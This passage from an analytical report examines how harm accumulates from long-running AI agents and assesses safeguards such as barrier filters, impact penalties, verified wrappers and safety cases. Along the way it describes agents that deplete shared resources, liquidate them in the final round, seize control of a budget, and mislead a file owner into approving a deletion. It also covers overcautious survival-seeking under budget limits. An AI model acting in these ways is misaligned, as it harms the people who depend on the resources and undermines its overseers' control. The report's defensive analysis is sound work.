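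The same formula can be written in terms of time. The owner's decision horizon is about 1/δ, and a full stock takes roughly 1/r to recover from a small loss. The best stock is therefore half the capacity multiplied by (1 − recovery time/horizon), and liquidation is optimal once the horizon is no longer than the recovery time. The table uses K = 100 and r = 0.04, so the recovery time is 25 steps.

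| Decision horizon | Best stock | Lasting catch per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 50 steps | 25 | 0.75 |
| 100 steps | 37.5 | 0.94 |
| 250 steps | 45 | 0.99 |
| No discounting | 50 | 1 |

An owner with a horizon of 50 steps keeps the stock at 25 and catches 0.75 per step. A stock of 25 is the lower balance point in the earlier example, so if the owner kept taking 0.75 after a bad season, the stock would collapse. The optimal policy avoids this by adjusting the catch to the size of the stock. According to *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979), the owner should stop fishing whenever the stock is below its best level and wait until it recovers.

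Fishing costs can protect the stock, because fish become harder to find as they become scarce. Diekert notes that this protection disappears for a species that always swims in dense schools, since the last school is as easy to catch as the first. Files also lack this protection, because deleting the last copy takes no more effort than deleting any other. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that if the net benefit is not simply proportional to the catch, a discount rate above the growth rate makes extinction optimal only when the initial stock is small. Past spending, by contrast, can lower the best stock. Clark and colleagues show that this happens once an owner has bought boats that never wear out and cannot be resold, because their price no longer affects the decision.

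In all these models, the owner who wipes out the stock has the biology and arithmetic right. A more capable agent with the same objective would exhaust the resource more reliably, so better performance on that objective is not evidence that the agent will avoid this kind of damage.

### Language-model agents that share a resource

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether a group of language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it. Most of the models they tried, which are now old, could not, even over the standard 12 rounds. The result was not mainly about short horizons. In GovSim's fishery, the fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A sole owner therefore gains by leaving a tonne of fish if γ is above 0.5, since two tonnes next round are then worth more than one now. But if five agents share the catch equally,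 an agent that leaves a tonne gets back only 0.4 of a tonne next round, so it may overfish even if it doesn't discount the next round at all.

*Theory of Scene* prompts each agent to work out a division of labour from its role and the shared situation, instead of predicting what the others will do, which is the usual method. With the same inputs, this better coordination raised the total gain in GovSim from 207 to 400. But it did not prevent the early failures or the final liquidation of the fishery in the 120-round runs described earlier. The total gain counts only what the agents take, so taking everything in the last round also raises it.

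An agent with a known end date gives no weight to anything after it, however patient the agent is before then. Finite mandates limit accumulated hazard, but they have this drawback. The company could counter it by giving the agent credit for the condition of the servers when it leaves. In the fishery, a credit of slightly more than one tonne for each tonne left would prevent the final liquidation. Somebody would have to measure the remaining stock, though, in a way the agent could not influence.

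An agent may also ignore damage because its task will end if things go badly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies agents that must stop when their budget runs out. Such an agent has limited liability because it can lose only what remains in its budget, while the person it works for may bear the rest of the loss.

In the paper's example, the budget is a user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends when it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise. The average effects on the user are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best for the user. But if satisfaction stands at 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. For the assistant, the averages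 are then 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the very detailed answer.

Working backwards from the last round shows how this choice depends on the number of rounds left. Suppose satisfaction is 30. The very detailed answer is best for the assistant with one or two rounds left, the two answers are equally good with three, and the moderate answer is better with four. The assistant has more to lose from the user leaving when more rounds remain. Concern about losing the user can also lead to excessive caution. The paper shows that agents under such constraints sometimes prefer the action with the best chance of survival to one with a higher expected reward.

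### Would a longer horizon help?

Lengthening the agent's horizon solves the problem in the examples so far, but in practice it is hard to train an agent on consequences that arrive late. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that when feedback comes only at the end of a long task, it is difficult to learn which of the agent's actions were responsible for the result.

A more serious objection to raising γ is that it also makes power more valuable to the agent. Suppose the file agent could take control of the storage budget by giving up 20 units of reward now, and then gain 1 at every later step. Those later gains are worth γ/(1 − γ) now, which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. The same increase in γ that made the agent refuse a harmful action would therefore make it take control of the budget. Here, a horizon of between 11 and 21 steps avoids both problems, but with other numbers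 there may be no such range.

A patient and capable agent may also pursue the wrong objective too well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a reward that depends only on outcomes and imperfectly captures what its designer wants. They call the result catastrophic if it is worse for the designer, by more than some margin, than the result of an agent acting without any knowledge. Under their conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe.

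Marklund and colleagues argue that, in a complex environment, the designer would have to supply a prohibitively large amount of information to make the agent safe. In a simplified version of the argument, an objective chosen without knowledge of the designer's wishes has a probability p of being safe to maximise. A designer who sends the agent k bits of information can select from at most 2ᵏ objectives, so the chance that any of them is safe is at most 2ᵏp. For an even chance of success, k must be at least log₂(1/p) − 1. This bound is large only if p is extremely small. Even if p were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the designer would need only about 1,000 bits, which is less than a page of text. The argument applies to real systems only if p is small enough to make the required amount of information prohibitive.

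The premise that random behaviour is safe also needs checking in each case. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with a coding agent for an energy grid, whose random code changes would hardly ever pass review. The premise would be false for a file agent with permission to delete anything, since random commands could easily destroy files. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A short horizon is one such limit, so lengthening it to prevent slow damage may remove a safeguard.

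Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that looking further ahead is not enough. They describe a car that merges a little assertively. It causes no collision, but the cars behind have to brake, and the braking spreads down the road. A series of such decisions can be unsafe even though each one is acceptable. Ma and colleagues say the system also needs a memory of what it did, how others responded, which of its assumptions failed and whether it recovered.

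Their article is a perspective piece with no experiment, and the claim is too strong for an agent whose model is correct. In the example with a capacity of 100, an agent that knew the repair rate and looked 90 steps ahead would predict the collapse. But if the agent believes that staff restore 2 per step when they really restore 1, it will predict that damage of 10 every five steps can continue forever. Extending the prediction from 10 steps to 10,000 would not correct this error, but a record of how long past repairs took would reveal it.

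### Staying within recoverable states

An alternative to making the agent care about the distant future is to forbid it to enter states from which it cannot recover. A state is *viable* if some sequence of actions from it keeps the system acceptable indefinitely. For a system with finitely many states, engineers can find the viable ones as follows:

1. List all the states that are acceptable now.
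2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead to a state that is not on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The set of viable states can be much smaller than the original list of acceptable ones. In the system with logistic growth and steady damage of 0.75 per step, suppose the company accepts any capacity above 10. A capacity of 20 is acceptable today, but it grows back by only 0.64 per step, which is less than the damage, so it will eventually fall below 10 whatever the agent does. Only capacities of 25 or more are viable.

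A *control barrier function* is a way to enforce such a limit while the agent is running. It measures the margin between the current state and the boundary of the safe region. A filter permits only actions that preserve at least a fixed share of that margin, say 90%. After n steps, at least 0.9ⁿ of the original margin remains, so the system never crosses the boundary. Suppose the engineers put the boundary at 30 to leave some slack. At a capacity of 75, the margin is 45, so the agent may lower capacity by up to 4.5 in one step. At 40, the agent may lower capacity by at most 1. At 30, the agent may only leave the system alone, which the filter permits because capacity then grows slightly.

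The filter needs a measurement of the current state, a model of how the state changes, and a limit on the model's error. It also needs at least one permissible action in every state inside the boundary. If the true growth rate is 0.03 instead of 0.04, every capacity below 50 leads to collapse, but the filter lets the agent go down to 30. Ma and colleagues treat such guarantees as conditional on their assumptions about dynamics, measurements and operating conditions, and want the system to check those assumptions as it runs. For the file agent, the safe region is easy to define as the states in which every needed file has a readable copy. But a corrupt backup can look complete, so the filter may classify an unsafe state as safe.

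Once an agent deletes the last copy of some data, no later action can restore it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that, for agents in finance, human review and rollback can control only reversible harm, and that irreversible harm must be prevented by putting the catastrophic action out of the agent's reach. This is right about rollback and about review after the action. But a person who must approve a deletion beforehand can also stop an irreversible loss, if they can see what is wrong. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) puts irreversibility at the centre of AI safety and proposes limits on the authority to make irreversible decisions, to mobilise physical resources, and to expand the system itself.

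### Limits on pace and waiting periods

A rate limit prevents damage from accumulating if it leaves enough time for repair between actions. If each action causes 10 units of damage and 1 unit is repaired per step, the agent may act once every 10 steps. If repairs sometimes take 20 steps, the agent may act only once every 20, so the company must know the longest likely recovery time. The limit must also apply to the shared system rather than to each agent, because five agents that each act every 10 steps will together cause damage every two steps on average.

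A limit that depends on the state of the system requires less foresight, because the agent does not need to estimate the recovery time. It waits until a measurement shows that the last repair is complete, as the owner of an overfished stock waits for the fish to recover. The measurement must be reliable, however, and work could stop permanently if the system never quite returns to its old state.

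Slowing an agent down also gives people time to intervene. Schweitzer observes that collapse is usually fast and recovery slow, so intervention should aim to slow the collapse, as central banks did in 2008 when they gave failing institutions more time. The company can use this time only if somebody checks for damage. Suppose seven members of staff each check the servers once a week. If they all check on Mondays, damage can go unseen for a week, but spreading the checks evenly cuts the longest gap to a day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the general result that staggering the checks of N observers divides the longest gap by N. It also finds that staggering does not speed up the detection of changes that show up only in statistics over many checks, since that depends on the total number of checks.

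A waiting period can make an irreversible action reversible for a time. The wrapper described earlier does this by moving deleted files to a recoverable store. If people take 180 days on average to notice a missing file, with the same chance each day, keeping deleted files for 60 days saves 28% of the needed ones. Keeping them for a year saves 87%, and saving 95% takes about 18 months. The right period depends on how long people take to notice a loss, which has little to do with how long the agent's task lasts. Keeping the files also uses storage, which the agent may have been trying to free up.

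### Charging for damage in advance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traced many side effects to incomplete objectives. A robot rewarded only for cleaning a room may knock over a vase if that lets it clean faster, because nothing else in the room affects its reward. An *impact penalty* reduces the agent's reward for such changes. One version penalizes the agent for destroying options, such as the ability to restore a file or reach an earlier state.

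The penalty is useful against slow damage because the agent incurs it immediately. In the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 1 for 50 steps, a penalty of 50 makes an agent with γ = 0.9 refuse the action. Any penalty above 1.05 is enough, because the agent already counts 8.95 of the total loss against the gain of 10. The penalty works without lengthening the agent's horizon, so it gives the agent no additional reason to acquire power that would benefit it later.

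Penalizing an agent for damage when it happens requires estimating the damage at that time, which means knowing which options the action destroys and how much each is worth. If every file counts equally, the penalty for deleting the only copy of the accounts is the same as for deleting a temporary file. Any penalty low enough to let the agent do its job would then also let it delete the accounts.

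The designer must also decide what to compare the result with. If the agent is penalized for every departure from the original state of the servers, it is penalized when staff delete their own files and has a reason to stop them. The designer can avoid this by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but that requires a model of what the staff and other programs would have done. A penalty also leaves some damage worthwhile to the agent if the gain is large enough, whereas a filter blocks that damage however large the gain.

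### Resetting and resuming

A reset policy is a second learned policy that returns the system to an earlier state. Before each risky action, the agent estimates whether the reset would still work afterwards, and does not act if the chance is too low. This limits the damage to what the reset can undo. The estimate depends on practice in similar situations, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A reset also cannot undo what has already left the servers, such as a sent email.

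An accurately restored state may still be the wrong one to resume from. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) found that a program in file-editing tasks could restore a saved state accurately and complete its task even though its rules did not allow it to resume from that state. The saved progress might be out of date, for example, or contain an earlier error that nobody had checked. For the file agent, last night's snapshot may include the folder it misfiled yesterday afternoon.

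Zhang and Liu therefore treat resuming as a separate decision. The system may continue automatically only if it can choose a starting point that the evidence supports and a recovery action it is permitted to take. To use this method, the company needs independent checks on its saved states and an up-to-date record of what the agent may do. It must also test recovery separately, because a finished task and a perfect copy of the old files do not show that the agent resumed from a permissible point.

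### When the means of recovery are running out

Recovery can fail because the agent spends too long working out what went wrong. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, describe a rescue robot underground with 14% of its battery left. The gas around it comes from either a methane leak or a fire. Testing for the cause would use 6% of the battery. For the same 6%, the robot could open the ventilation doors, which would let it leave by the main shaft in either case, so it would no longer need to know the cause. It cannot do both and still have enough battery to get out.

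The file agent may face the same choice. Suppose a disk is filling up because of either a runaway log or a repeating backup job. Finding the cause takes six hours, and the repair takes another three. The agent could instead spend four hours attaching a spare disk and two more pausing all new writing until the staff arrive, which works for both faults. The shortest guaranteed recovery therefore takes six hours. Guo and Wang call this minimum the last identifiable margin, and for problems without random outcomes they compute it by working backwards through all possible actions. If the agent has eight hours left and spends three of them on an unfinished diagnosis, it can no longer guarantee a recovery either way.

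They also prove how much evidence the agent needs when outcomes are random. Let η be the allowed probability of choosing a wrong recovery plan. Let g be the probability, under one fault, that the agent stops in a state where a single plan works for both faults. The expected evidence for distinguishing the two, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, must be at least

(1 − η − g) ln[(1 − η − g)/η] + (η + g) ln[(η + g)/(1 − η)],

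as long as g is below 1 − 2η. For larger g, the agent needs no such evidence.

The result is correct. In a state where no plan works for both faults, the probability that the agent chooses a plan that works for the first must be at least 1 − η − g if the first fault is real, and at most η if the second is. Only a difference in what the agent observes can produce this gap. For η = 0.05, the observations must supply at least 2.65 nats of information when g = 0 and 0.69 when g = 0.5. If each diagnostic check supplies 0.1 nats, the lower bound on the expected number of checks falls from 27 to 7.

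For realistic problems, Guo and Wang propose a planner with a risk budget. The planner keeps a set of faults that the evidence has not ruled out. It looks a few steps ahead for plans whose estimated failure probability stays within the budget for each fault in the set, and chooses the one with the best worst-case chance of success. The true failure probability is then at most the estimated risk plus the chance that the real fault is missing from the set. If no plan fits the budget, the planner falls back on one it has already certified for all the remaining faults. If it has none, it takes the least risky plan, whose risk may exceed the budget.

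In simulated failures of computer services and in a grid world with hidden damage, the planner recovered more often than the alternatives that also kept within the risk limit. In the comparison that best isolates the reason, sham actions of equal cost replaced the actions that make one plan work for several faults, and the planner's advantage disappeared. Both benchmarks are abstract, and the planner starts with a great deal of information: a list of possible faults, a library of recovery plans, and estimates of each action's cost and effect on the system. If the disk is filling up for a third reason, such as an attack that encrypts files and writes new copies, the planner's guarantee does not cover it.

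## Can proofs about the system itself get around these limits?

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it uses something they have in common. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even. Testing individual numbers could not establish this. For a learned system, the proof has to start from the weights, since they determine what the system does with untested inputs. The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to such a proof, because two agents of the same design that behave differently on any input must have different weights.

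### Bounding a network's output

The simplest method, *bound propagation*, follows a whole range of inputs through the network. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output zero whenever the sum they receive is negative:

a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x).

The output is a safety score of 1.2 − a − b, and the property to prove is that this score is always positive. For inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, the calculation is as follows:

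1. 2x − 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so a lies between 0 and 0.4.
2. 1 − 2x also lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so b lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The score is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4.

A few subtractions have proved the property for infinitely many inputs. Over the full range from 0 to 1, however, a and b can each reach 1, so the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.8, while the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because the calculation allows a and b to be large at the same time, although one of them is always zero. A verifier can correct this by splitting the range at 0.5. a is zero below 0.5 and b is zero above it. The score is at least 0.2 in both halves, so the property holds for every input.

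Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Agarwal tried bound propagation without splitting on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square. The method certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal attributes the failure on the whole square to the paper's statistical theorem. A simpler explanation is that the bounds were loose, as in the two-neuron example, or that the property was false somewhere. The network was right at only 95% of the grid points. Because the network is small, a verifier that splits cases could probably determine which explanation is correct.

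Practical verifiers calculate tighter bounds and split only where they need to. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced one such verifier, Reluplex, and used it on networks of 300 neurons from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but mostly for the narrow property that no small change to a given picture alters the answer. In 2026 Agarwal described complete verification as practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers, when the property consists of linear conditions. Agarwal also described how much of a current language model's input space a verifier could cover as an open question. The file agent's property is also difficult to state as linear conditions, because whether a backup is readable depends on the server, and the network's inputs may not contain that information.

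### Why verification can take too long

Katz and colleagues also proved that a basic form of the problem is NP-complete, that of deciding whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output meet given linear conditions, such as a safety score below zero. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a neuron can compute "or". Similar constructions give "and" and "not". Extra neurons exclude values between 0 and 1, so finding an unsafe input means finding values that make the formula true. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this quickly for every formula, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, no algorithm can quickly verify every network, although particular networks may be easy to verify.

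Agarwal's first theorem applies this to verifiers. If P ≠ NP, no verifier for ReLU networks can be sound, complete and *tractable*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Agarwal calls this a trilemma, because a verifier can have any two of these properties:

- A verifier that splits every case is sound and complete, but it may take exponentially long.
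- Bound propagation without splitting is sound and tractable, but it fails to certify some safe networks.
- A benchmark with a pass mark low enough for every safe network is complete and tractable, but some unsafe networks pass too.

The trilemma holds for properties that can encode logical formulas, such as those of Katz and colleagues, but not for every non-trivial property, contrary to Agarwal's claim. For example, a verifier can check whether a network refuses one particular request by running the network on that request once.

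Agarwal derives the trilemma from both the first theorem and the statistical theorem, but the first is enough. The statistical theorem concerns the number of queries, so it does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights. Extending it to such verifiers would prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem, because if P = NP, a fast verifier that is both sound and complete exists for linear properties of ReLU networks. Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP is therefore wrong for verifiers that read the weights.

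### Programs that may run for ever

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to programs with no limit on time or memory. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For a safety property, it goes like this:

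1. Suppose that a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever deletes a protected file.
2. Take any program M, and write a new program that first runs M internally, without letting it affect anything outside, and deletes the file if M stops.
3. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so the checker's answer also reveals whether M stops.
4. No algorithm can reveal that for every M, so no such checker exists.

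The same proof works for other properties. A program that runs for ever and does nothing visible either has the property or lacks it. We choose a second program for which the opposite is true, and replace the deletion in step 2 with the second program's behaviour.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed language model. As Agarwal notes, a model with a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and finite numerical precision cannot carry out every possible computation. It has finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs. A verifier that reads the weights may need far fewer steps, but the result of Katz and colleagues means this is not guaranteed.

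### What the theorems of 2026 rule out

Several papers from 2026 apply such results to AI agents. They typically conclude that for every sound certification method, there is a safe agent it fails to certify. This is much weaker than saying that some safe agent can't be certified by any sound method. For any safe agent, a method that certifies only that agent is sound. Its users still need a reason to believe that the agent is safe, and an engineer who builds an agent to be checked may be able to give them one.

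*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* concerns agents that consist of a model connected to a device that can run any program. Such an agent repeatedly requests a program and adds the result to its context, and it is unsafe if it ever requests a program that behaves like a known dangerous one. For any sound verification method, meaning one that certifies only safe agents, the paper constructs a safe agent that the method fails to certify. In each round, this agent simulates the method on itself for one more step, and it requests the dangerous program only if the simulation shows that the method certifies the agent. A sound method can never do so, because certification would lead the agent to make the dangerous request. The agent therefore makes only harmless requests and is safe.

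The proof is correct, but anyone who follows it knows that this agent is safe and can add it to the certified list. The extended method then fails to certify a different safe agent. It may still be possible to certify a particular agent, especially one that has no command for running programs. A list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can pass it any program as data.

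The paper also considers agents with limits on running time, context and the size of stored values. Safety is then decidable if someone can recognise the dangerous programs, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. A verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine every possible context, which means just over ten billion if the context holds ten digits. A verifier that reads the agent's description can sometimes do this with much less work. The hardness result also doesn't exclude a short proof for one agent, because it concerns a family of problems in which the inputs and the limits keep growing.

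In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper who reads a program's code before deciding whether it may run. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit. Every rule must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the program must never perform a forbidden action, running it will eventually expose any violation, but no sound rulebook can clear every safe program. If the requirement is instead that the program's published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no sound rulebook can confirm every violation either.

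Pérez-Acle traces this to a general condition. Checkable evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour for every program that meets it only if a finite record of the program's behaviour is enough to establish the requirement. Such a record can establish that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", because nothing the program does later can undo this, but it can't establish that the program "never deletes a protected file", because a deletion could happen after the record ends.

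With a time limit, all these questions become decidable, but checking some short programs takes about as long as running them up to the limit. Such a program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker gives before the limit is wrong. Programs like this seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs, excluding those the analysis could not classify, 1.6% were unsafe. Eight-step tests missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe program of any length. These rates should not be applied to AI agents, because random sequences of up to 24 instructions are a poor model of the code agents write.

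Pérez-Acle also states that a gatekeeper can work exactly when there is a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. The verifier for extensions to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already works this way. It admits only extensions it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. Programmers can write their extensions in a form the verifier accepts.

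*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers both fixed systems and systems that modify themselves. Rice's theorem is the main obstacle for a fixed system that can carry out any computation. For finite systems, the paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list every statement that is true in all finite structures. This rules out a general method for certifying safety across hardware configurations of every size. But Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can decide safety for one fixed finite structure. The paper therefore does not rule out certifying one fixed system, although the search may take far too long.

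The theorem about self-modification concerns a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the successor is safe, even when x is known to be safe.

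The paper's own example refutes that conclusion. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a program that can answer only the input 0. The successor is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" for it is always correct. The original question was undecidable only because no algorithm can decide in general whether x itself is safe.

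People can also certify lasting safety for some systems whose behaviour never stops changing. Suppose each new version of a program adds 1 to every answer the previous version gave. The behaviour changes at every step, but if the first version always answers, so do all the later ones. A designer can thus choose a form of self-modification that makes the proof easy. The theorem applies to methods that must work for arbitrary programs under a self-modification rule that can make a safe program unsafe.

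Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents each individual decision as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a long random string has high complexity. Hasan proves that, for any fixed and sound proof system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" for any string x.

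Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If the system could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search the system's proofs for the first such statement for a given n and print x. This program takes only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n, this total is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

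But the obstacle is the claim about complexity, which a safety verifier does not need to prove. Suppose the policy forbids every delete command. A verifier can check the command field and ignore the rest of the record, however random it is, so it can certify every compliant record. Hasan's corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity, is therefore false for this policy. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision. This can be useful, but if the corollary were true, it would also count against that remedy, because a fixed verifier has to check the attached proofs.

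### Are safe systems too rare to find?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that training has practically no chance of producing a safe system. Its geometric theorem states that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from any ordinary continuous distribution are safe with probability zero. The proof sketch describes the boundary between safe and unsafe settings as a thin surface that a small change in the weights can cross. This suggests that the boundary has measure zero, but it doesn't show that the whole safe region does.

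The two-neuron network is a counterexample. Seven numbers define it, four in the neurons and three in the output. If each changes by up to 0.02, in any combination, the safety score stays above 0.1 for every input. The safe settings therefore include a small seven-dimensional cube, which has positive volume. Yao's own experiment also found safe settings by chance. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 0.01.

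Even a correct theorem of this kind would have little bearing on trained systems, because training does not choose weights at random. For example, two random numbers between 0 and 1 are equal with probability zero, but a procedure that replaces both with their average makes them equal in one step. Yao would have to analyse the training procedure to show that training cannot reach safe settings. Yao claims that a typical training path misses the safe set, but this assumes that the set is even thinner than measure zero requires. It also assumes that the path bears no special relation to the set, whereas developers choose the training objective to create such a relation.

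Yao makes a similar argument from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learned system's error based on how far training has moved it from a prior distribution. If the safe set has measure zero under the prior, moving all the probability onto that set counts as an infinite distance, and Yao infers that learning to be safe would take infinite data. But the theory gives an upper bound on the error. An infinite distance makes this bound infinite and therefore uninformative, which does not show that the error must be large.

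### Proving something about a smaller program

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by proving a property of the software around the model rather than of the model itself. Moon and Varshney (2026) do this in *Containment Verification* for an agent framework, the conventional program that carries out a model's requests. The framework accepts only certain types of action, such as copying a file, and each action may have an effect outside the framework. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses among these actions, so it covers hostile models as well as careless ones.

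Engineers first write a simplified model of an agent framework and prove that no sequence of actions, however long, makes the model produce a forbidden effect. They then prove that every step of the real program corresponds to a step of the model with a matching effect, and that if the model's effect is allowed, the program's is too. By induction, the real program never produces a forbidden effect either. The theorem is correct. Moon and Varshney applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework for language-model agents, and checked the proofs with Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker.

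The company could use this method for the wrapper around its file agent. The wrapper permits a permanent deletion only after a check has found a second readable copy. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the wrapper only has to decide whether to allow the current request, without predicting what the agent will do. It may also refuse requests that would have been harmless. If the proof's assumptions hold, the risk does not accumulate over 547,500 commands, because the proof covers every one.

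The main assumption is what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*: the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified layer. An agent allowed to run arbitrary code could violate this assumption unless something else confines the code. A fault in the operating system could also let the agent bypass the layer, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had existed for nearly a decade. The company would also have to trust the written policy, the proof checker, the compiler, and that the modelled effects match the real ones.

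The policy can refer only to actions, effects and states that the layer represents, so it cannot require the agent to be truthful. If the policy lets a file's owner approve a deletion, the agent could mislead the owner and then delete the file without breaking any rule. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications and proofs, with restrictions to prevent specifications that any program would satisfy. Dafny can find a mistake in a proof but cannot determine whether the specification expresses what the company wants.

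If nobody can write down which states are safe, engineers can try to learn a *runtime certificate*, in effect a control barrier function fitted to logs. The certificate can work with different controllers because it checks only the state and the proposed action. But its guarantee holds only if its safety margin is correct in every state the system can reach, and the logs cover only the states that earlier controllers visited.

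If engineers hold back 30,000 random log entries while fitting the certificate, and all of them satisfy its conditions, the rule of three limits the violation rate to about one in 10,000 steps drawn from the same source. That rate would still allow dozens of violations over three years, even if the new agent visited the same kinds of states as its predecessors. A proof that covered every state would rule out these violations, but it would need a correct model of how the servers respond to each command.

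### The premises that remain

Any proof about a system in use has premises that only observation can support. Agarwal suggests that ensuring a verified region covers the inputs that will occur is harder than verifying the region. For the file agent's wrapper, the critical premise is that the check for a second readable copy gives the right answer. The proof shows that the wrapper never deletes a file unless the check reports such a copy. If the check accepts a corrupt backup, the wrapper deletes the last good copy even though the proof is still valid.

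Risk can accumulate again through such a premise. If the wrapper allows five permanent deletions a day, claiming a 95% chance of surviving three years still requires the 320,000 clean tests calculated earlier. Those tests must now test the check, on backups like those in use, and the company would have to repeat them if it changed provider.

The proof has still made the testing easier. The company can test the check by restoring backups in bulk, without running the agent. The results remain relevant when the developer updates the model, as long as the new version does not change which backups the wrapper has to judge. A simple program that compares a restored file with the original also behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

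## How can incomplete pieces of evidence be combined into a safety case?

The company now has several reasons to trust its file agent: a proof about the wrapper, bulk tests of the check for a second readable copy, a monitor that logs forbidden attempts, and a store that temporarily keeps deleted files. Each leaves gaps, and the company has to weigh them together. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a *safety case* for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting.

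### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top-level claim. For the file agent, it could be that there is at least a 95% chance of getting through three years without the agent permanently deleting a file that has no other readable copy. The argument divides this into smaller claims:

1. The agent can delete files permanently only through the wrapper.
2. The wrapper allows at most five such deletions a day, each only after the check reports a second readable copy.
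3. The check wrongly reports a readable copy at most once in about 107,000 deletions.

If all three claims are true, the top-level claim follows, because only 5,475 such deletions occur in three years. An audit of the agent's permissions supports the first claim, the proof supports the second, and 320,000 clean tests support the third.

The step from those tests to the third claim is the weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. To meet this standard, the company has to add premises, for example that the tested backups are a random sample of those the check will be used on and that the testers noticed every wrong report. These premises do not make the check more reliable, but a reviewer can see from them which assumptions to examine. For instance, a change of backup provider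 makes the first premise false.

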